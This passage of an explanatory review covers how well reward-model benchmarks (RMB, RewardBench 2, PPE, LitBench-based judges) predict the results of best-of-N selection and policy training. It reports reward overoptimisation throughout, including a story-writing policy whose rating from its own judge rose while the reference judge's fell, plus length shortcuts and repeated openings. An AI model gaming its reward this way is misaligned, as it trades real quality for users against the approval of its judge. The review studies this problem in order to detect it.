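Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate preference model, doesn't avoid overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of policies trained this way by how often GPT-4 preferred their outputs. The same curve fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic. Adding a length correction didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut doesn't guarantee that the policy won't find others.

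### Choosing among a few answers

A fixed test can predict best-of-N results fairly well when N is small. *RMB* had scalar reward models choose among five answers and scored the chosen answers on three outside benchmarks. It then used Spearman correlation to compare the reward models' ranking by these results with their rankings on RMB and RewardBench. The correlations were positive for RMB and poor for RewardBench. RMB's best-of-N items, which require the model to rank one answer above several worse ones, generally predicted the results better than its pairwise items did.

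GPT-4 scored RMB's answers and also judges Arena-Hard, one of the three outside benchmarks, which could explain part of RMB's advantage. The search also covered only five answers, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger study with RewardBench 2. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. Scores on the factuality items predicted that quality best.

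This correlation depends on the generator. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger chatbots, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 113 models also cover a wide range of ability, which raises the correlation. For the 17 that the researchers later used for training, the correlation is 0.91, but it drops to 0.65 without the three controls trained on flipped labels.

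A more direct test plots quality against the number of answers. In PPE's correctness set, each prompt has 32 answers already marked right or wrong. Frick and colleagues draw K of them at random, take the one the reward model scores highest, and record how often that answer is right for each K from 1 to 32. On one set of programming problems, many reward models selected the right answer less often as K increased. InternLM2 7B, for example, scored the right answer higher in only 44% of right-wrong pairs on these problems, compared with 73% in mathematics, so giving it more programs to choose from would tend to make the result worse.

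No extra labels are needed for the smaller values of K. If a prompt has M labelled answers, the one that the model ranks in place j is its favourite among K random draws with probability

$$\binom{M-j}{K-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{K}$$

Multiplying each answer's quality by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected quality at K. A researcher with readers' ratings of 32 stories per prompt could draw the same curve for writing. That curve would add to the human check on LitBench's model, in which readers compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories.

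### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict the results of training. They chose nine popular reward models, most of them near the top of RewardBench, and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and a randomly picked one became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the copies on these pairs with offline DPO, then put all nine on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 user votes.

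The next table shows each policy's Arena score and the percentage accuracy of the reward model used to train it, measured separately on users' votes for hard prompts and on right-wrong pairs.

| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Users' votes, hard prompts | Right-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1 | 60 |
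| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6 | 61 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 62.4 | 61 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 59.3 | 61 |

The untrained chatbot scored 1178. Four policies scored slightly below it, but every score has a margin of about ±10 points, so training with their reward models made no detectable difference. The best policy's 38-point lead over the untrained chatbot means users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time.

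The Skywork papers give RewardBench scores for five of these nine top models, and those scores have a correlation of −0.73 with the Arena scores. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.43, so the true relationship could be flat. Even then, RewardBench scores wouldn't help someone choose among the top models. Range restriction could have weakened a positive correlation here, but it can't explain a negative one.

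PPE's own measures correlated better with the Arena scores. Across the nine models in the table, the correlation was 0.71 for accuracy on the hard-prompt votes and 0.60 for accuracy on right-wrong pairs. Frick and colleagues report 0.77 for their benchmark, but with nine models the 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measure and subject, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate.

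Some measures had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. One was how well a reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots whose answers appear in the votes matched the users' ranking. On hard prompts, Skywork Gemma had the highest Spearman correlation with the users' ranking of the nine reward models, at 0.95, but it also had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy was no better than the untrained chatbot. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the project, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit reward models meant for training and rank correlation those meant for comparing chatbots. This makes sense because errors on single answers average out over thousands of answers, whereas training uses one pair at a time.

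Even accuracy on users' votes can be misleading. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name scores text only by length, was right on 59.8% of the hard-prompt votes. OffsetBias was right on 59.1%, but it trained the fourth-best policy. On right-wrong pairs, OffsetBias scored 64% and the length baseline scored 46%, which gave a better idea of OffsetBias's value.

A reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompts predicted the Arena score better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any single category. They again chose the category after seeing the results, so a new set of reward models would be a fairer test.

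### Training with RewardBench 2's models

In offline DPO, a policy learns from only one round of a reward model's choices, and Frick and colleagues warn that methods with repeated rounds may be more prone to overoptimisation. Malik and colleagues used PPO, which has repeated rounds, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their own reward models. They averaged each policy's scores over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The starting policy averaged 54.1. The table shows seven of the 17.

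| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, one epoch at a high learning rate | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
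| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

Nine reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on the prompts used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. For these models, benchmark scores were enough to identify a bad reward model but not to pick the best of the good ones.

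The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17, but the policies trained with them gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points, and the matched models produced gains of 5.4 to 6.6. Excluding the three controls, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of −0.72 with PPO results but 0.65 with best-of-16 results for the same models.

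The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers from the Tulu policy, but training the same policy on their scores later failed. Their scores evidently identified good answers from the starting policy. The problem seems to arise either as the policy changes or from the size of the scores, since best-of-N sampling uses only their order. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, starting from a model related to their policy, rather than use the high-scoring model itself.

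The advice is sensible, but the experiment used only one starting policy. Llama-based reward models may train every policy badly, in which case shared origins wouldn't explain the result. Training a Llama policy with both Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models would settle this. Malik and colleagues also report each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, so these figures wouldn't show a fall in quality later in training.

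### The spread of scores

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still improve a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of training also depends on how widely the scores vary across the policy's own answers. If all the answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, none is much better or worse than expected, and each update barely changes the policy.

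Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true qualities 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so it orders all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, and gets one of the three pairs wrong. For a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, the average true quality q̄ at first rises at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(q_i - \bar{q})(r_i - \bar{r})$$

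where πᵢ is the probability of answer i, qᵢ its true quality, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score. This is 0.2/9 for the accurate model and 1/9 for the inaccurate one, so quality at first rises five times as fast with the inaccurate model. If training continues long enough, the accurate model leads the policy to the best answer and the inaccurate one leads it to the middling answer. The less accurate model is therefore the better teacher only for a limited amount of training.

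A uniformly narrow spread is easy to fix, because multiplying the accurate model's scores by ten would make the policy learn ten times as fast. The problem is harder to fix when scores vary widely for one policy's answers but barely for another's. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can therefore need different reward models, and that no benchmark can identify the best one if it measures only accuracy or ignores the policy.

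This might explain why the Llama-based reward models trained Tulu poorly, but Malik and colleagues don't report the spread of the models' scores. A developer could measure it with little compute by having the starting policy write 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them and calculating the standard deviation for each prompt. The argument applies to methods such as PPO that use the size of the scores. A narrow spread doesn't slow down best-of-N sampling or DPO, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

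### Training a story writer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) is the most relevant study for writing quality. It compares two kinds of generative judge for training story-writing policies: answer-only judges, which give just a verdict, and thinking judges, which reason first.

The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 of LitBench's story pairs. It matched Reddit's votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used its labels for about 22,000 other pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to predict the label directly, while thinking judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning ending in the right verdict. At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference judge on held-out pairs more often than the answer-only judges did.

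The researchers then used each small judge to train a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the training program discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories for the reference judge to compare with other stories. They converted the results to Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

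In seven of eight settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating than the policy trained by a thinking judge. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which did slightly better with a thinking judge. The average lead for the answer-only judge was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero.

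One run shows clear overoptimisation. A thinking judge and a policy, each with 4 billion parameters, trained together for 460 steps. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 with its own judge but fell from 803 to 501 with the reference judge. By the reference judge's ratings, stories from step 320 would win about 85% of comparisons with stories from step 460.

The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because this policy's rating changed by 76 points in ten steps, from 577 at step 450 to 501 at step 460. The 803 is also the highest of nearly 50 measurements, so luck probably contributed to it. But the 302-point drop is much larger than that ten-step change, and ratings also fell more with thinking judges across all eight settings. Policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between the peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for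 those trained with answer-only judges.

Further training of a judge didn't always lead to better policies when the judge was used to train them. A thinking judge that agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of pairs produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%. This comparison rests on one run of each, but it suggests that developers should save several versions of a judge and try training policies with others besides the most accurate one.

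Moving further from the starting policy didn't necessarily make the stories worse. DPO has a setting that restrains how far the policy moves. With an answer-only judge, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1122. A developer who kept the policy close to its starting point would have missed most of this improvement.

High ratings also hid repetition. In the setting where both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line. Someone who read ten of the stories would notice this, but pairwise comparisons can't detect it because the judge sees only two stories at a time.

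The study doesn't show that answer-only judges train policies whose stories people prefer. The reference judge is also an answer-only model, from the same Qwen3 family as the small judges. If answer-only models share biases that people don't have, a policy trained with one of them will score higher with another. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Each setting had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

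In one check, the researchers had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the policies' best checkpoints in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 42 to 63%), whereas the reference judge's ratings imply about 60 wins. The result doesn't establish which policy is better, but it suggests that the answer-only policies' advantage depends on the judge.

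### Which decisions a fixed test can support

The right test depends on how hard the developer will search for high scores and whether the text generator will change in the process.

| Planned use | Most useful fixed test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two finished texts | Pairwise accuracy on similar texts, judged by the intended readers | The texts or the readers may differ from those in the test |
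| Keeping the best of N drafts | Quality of the model's favourite as the number of drafts rises to N, using the same generator | The model may overrate a kind of text too rare to appear in the test |
| Comparing text generators | Rank correlation with readers' order of the generators | The model may still misjudge individual texts |
| Training a policy | Accuracy, to rule out poor models, and the spread of scores on the policy's own texts if the method uses it | The policy may learn to write texts that the model overrates |

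For training, none of these tests can replace a trial run in which people compare texts from several checkpoints. A collapse as large as the story writer's would be easy to detect if readers agreed with the reference judge. They would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time, and 40 independent comparisons would measure that to within about 11 points. If readers preferred the earlier version only 55% of the time, detecting the decline would take about 400 comparisons. People also need to check for faults that the comparisons don't measure, such as the repeated opening lines, or the less accurate claims that Hackenburg and colleagues found when a reward model selected the most persuasive replies.
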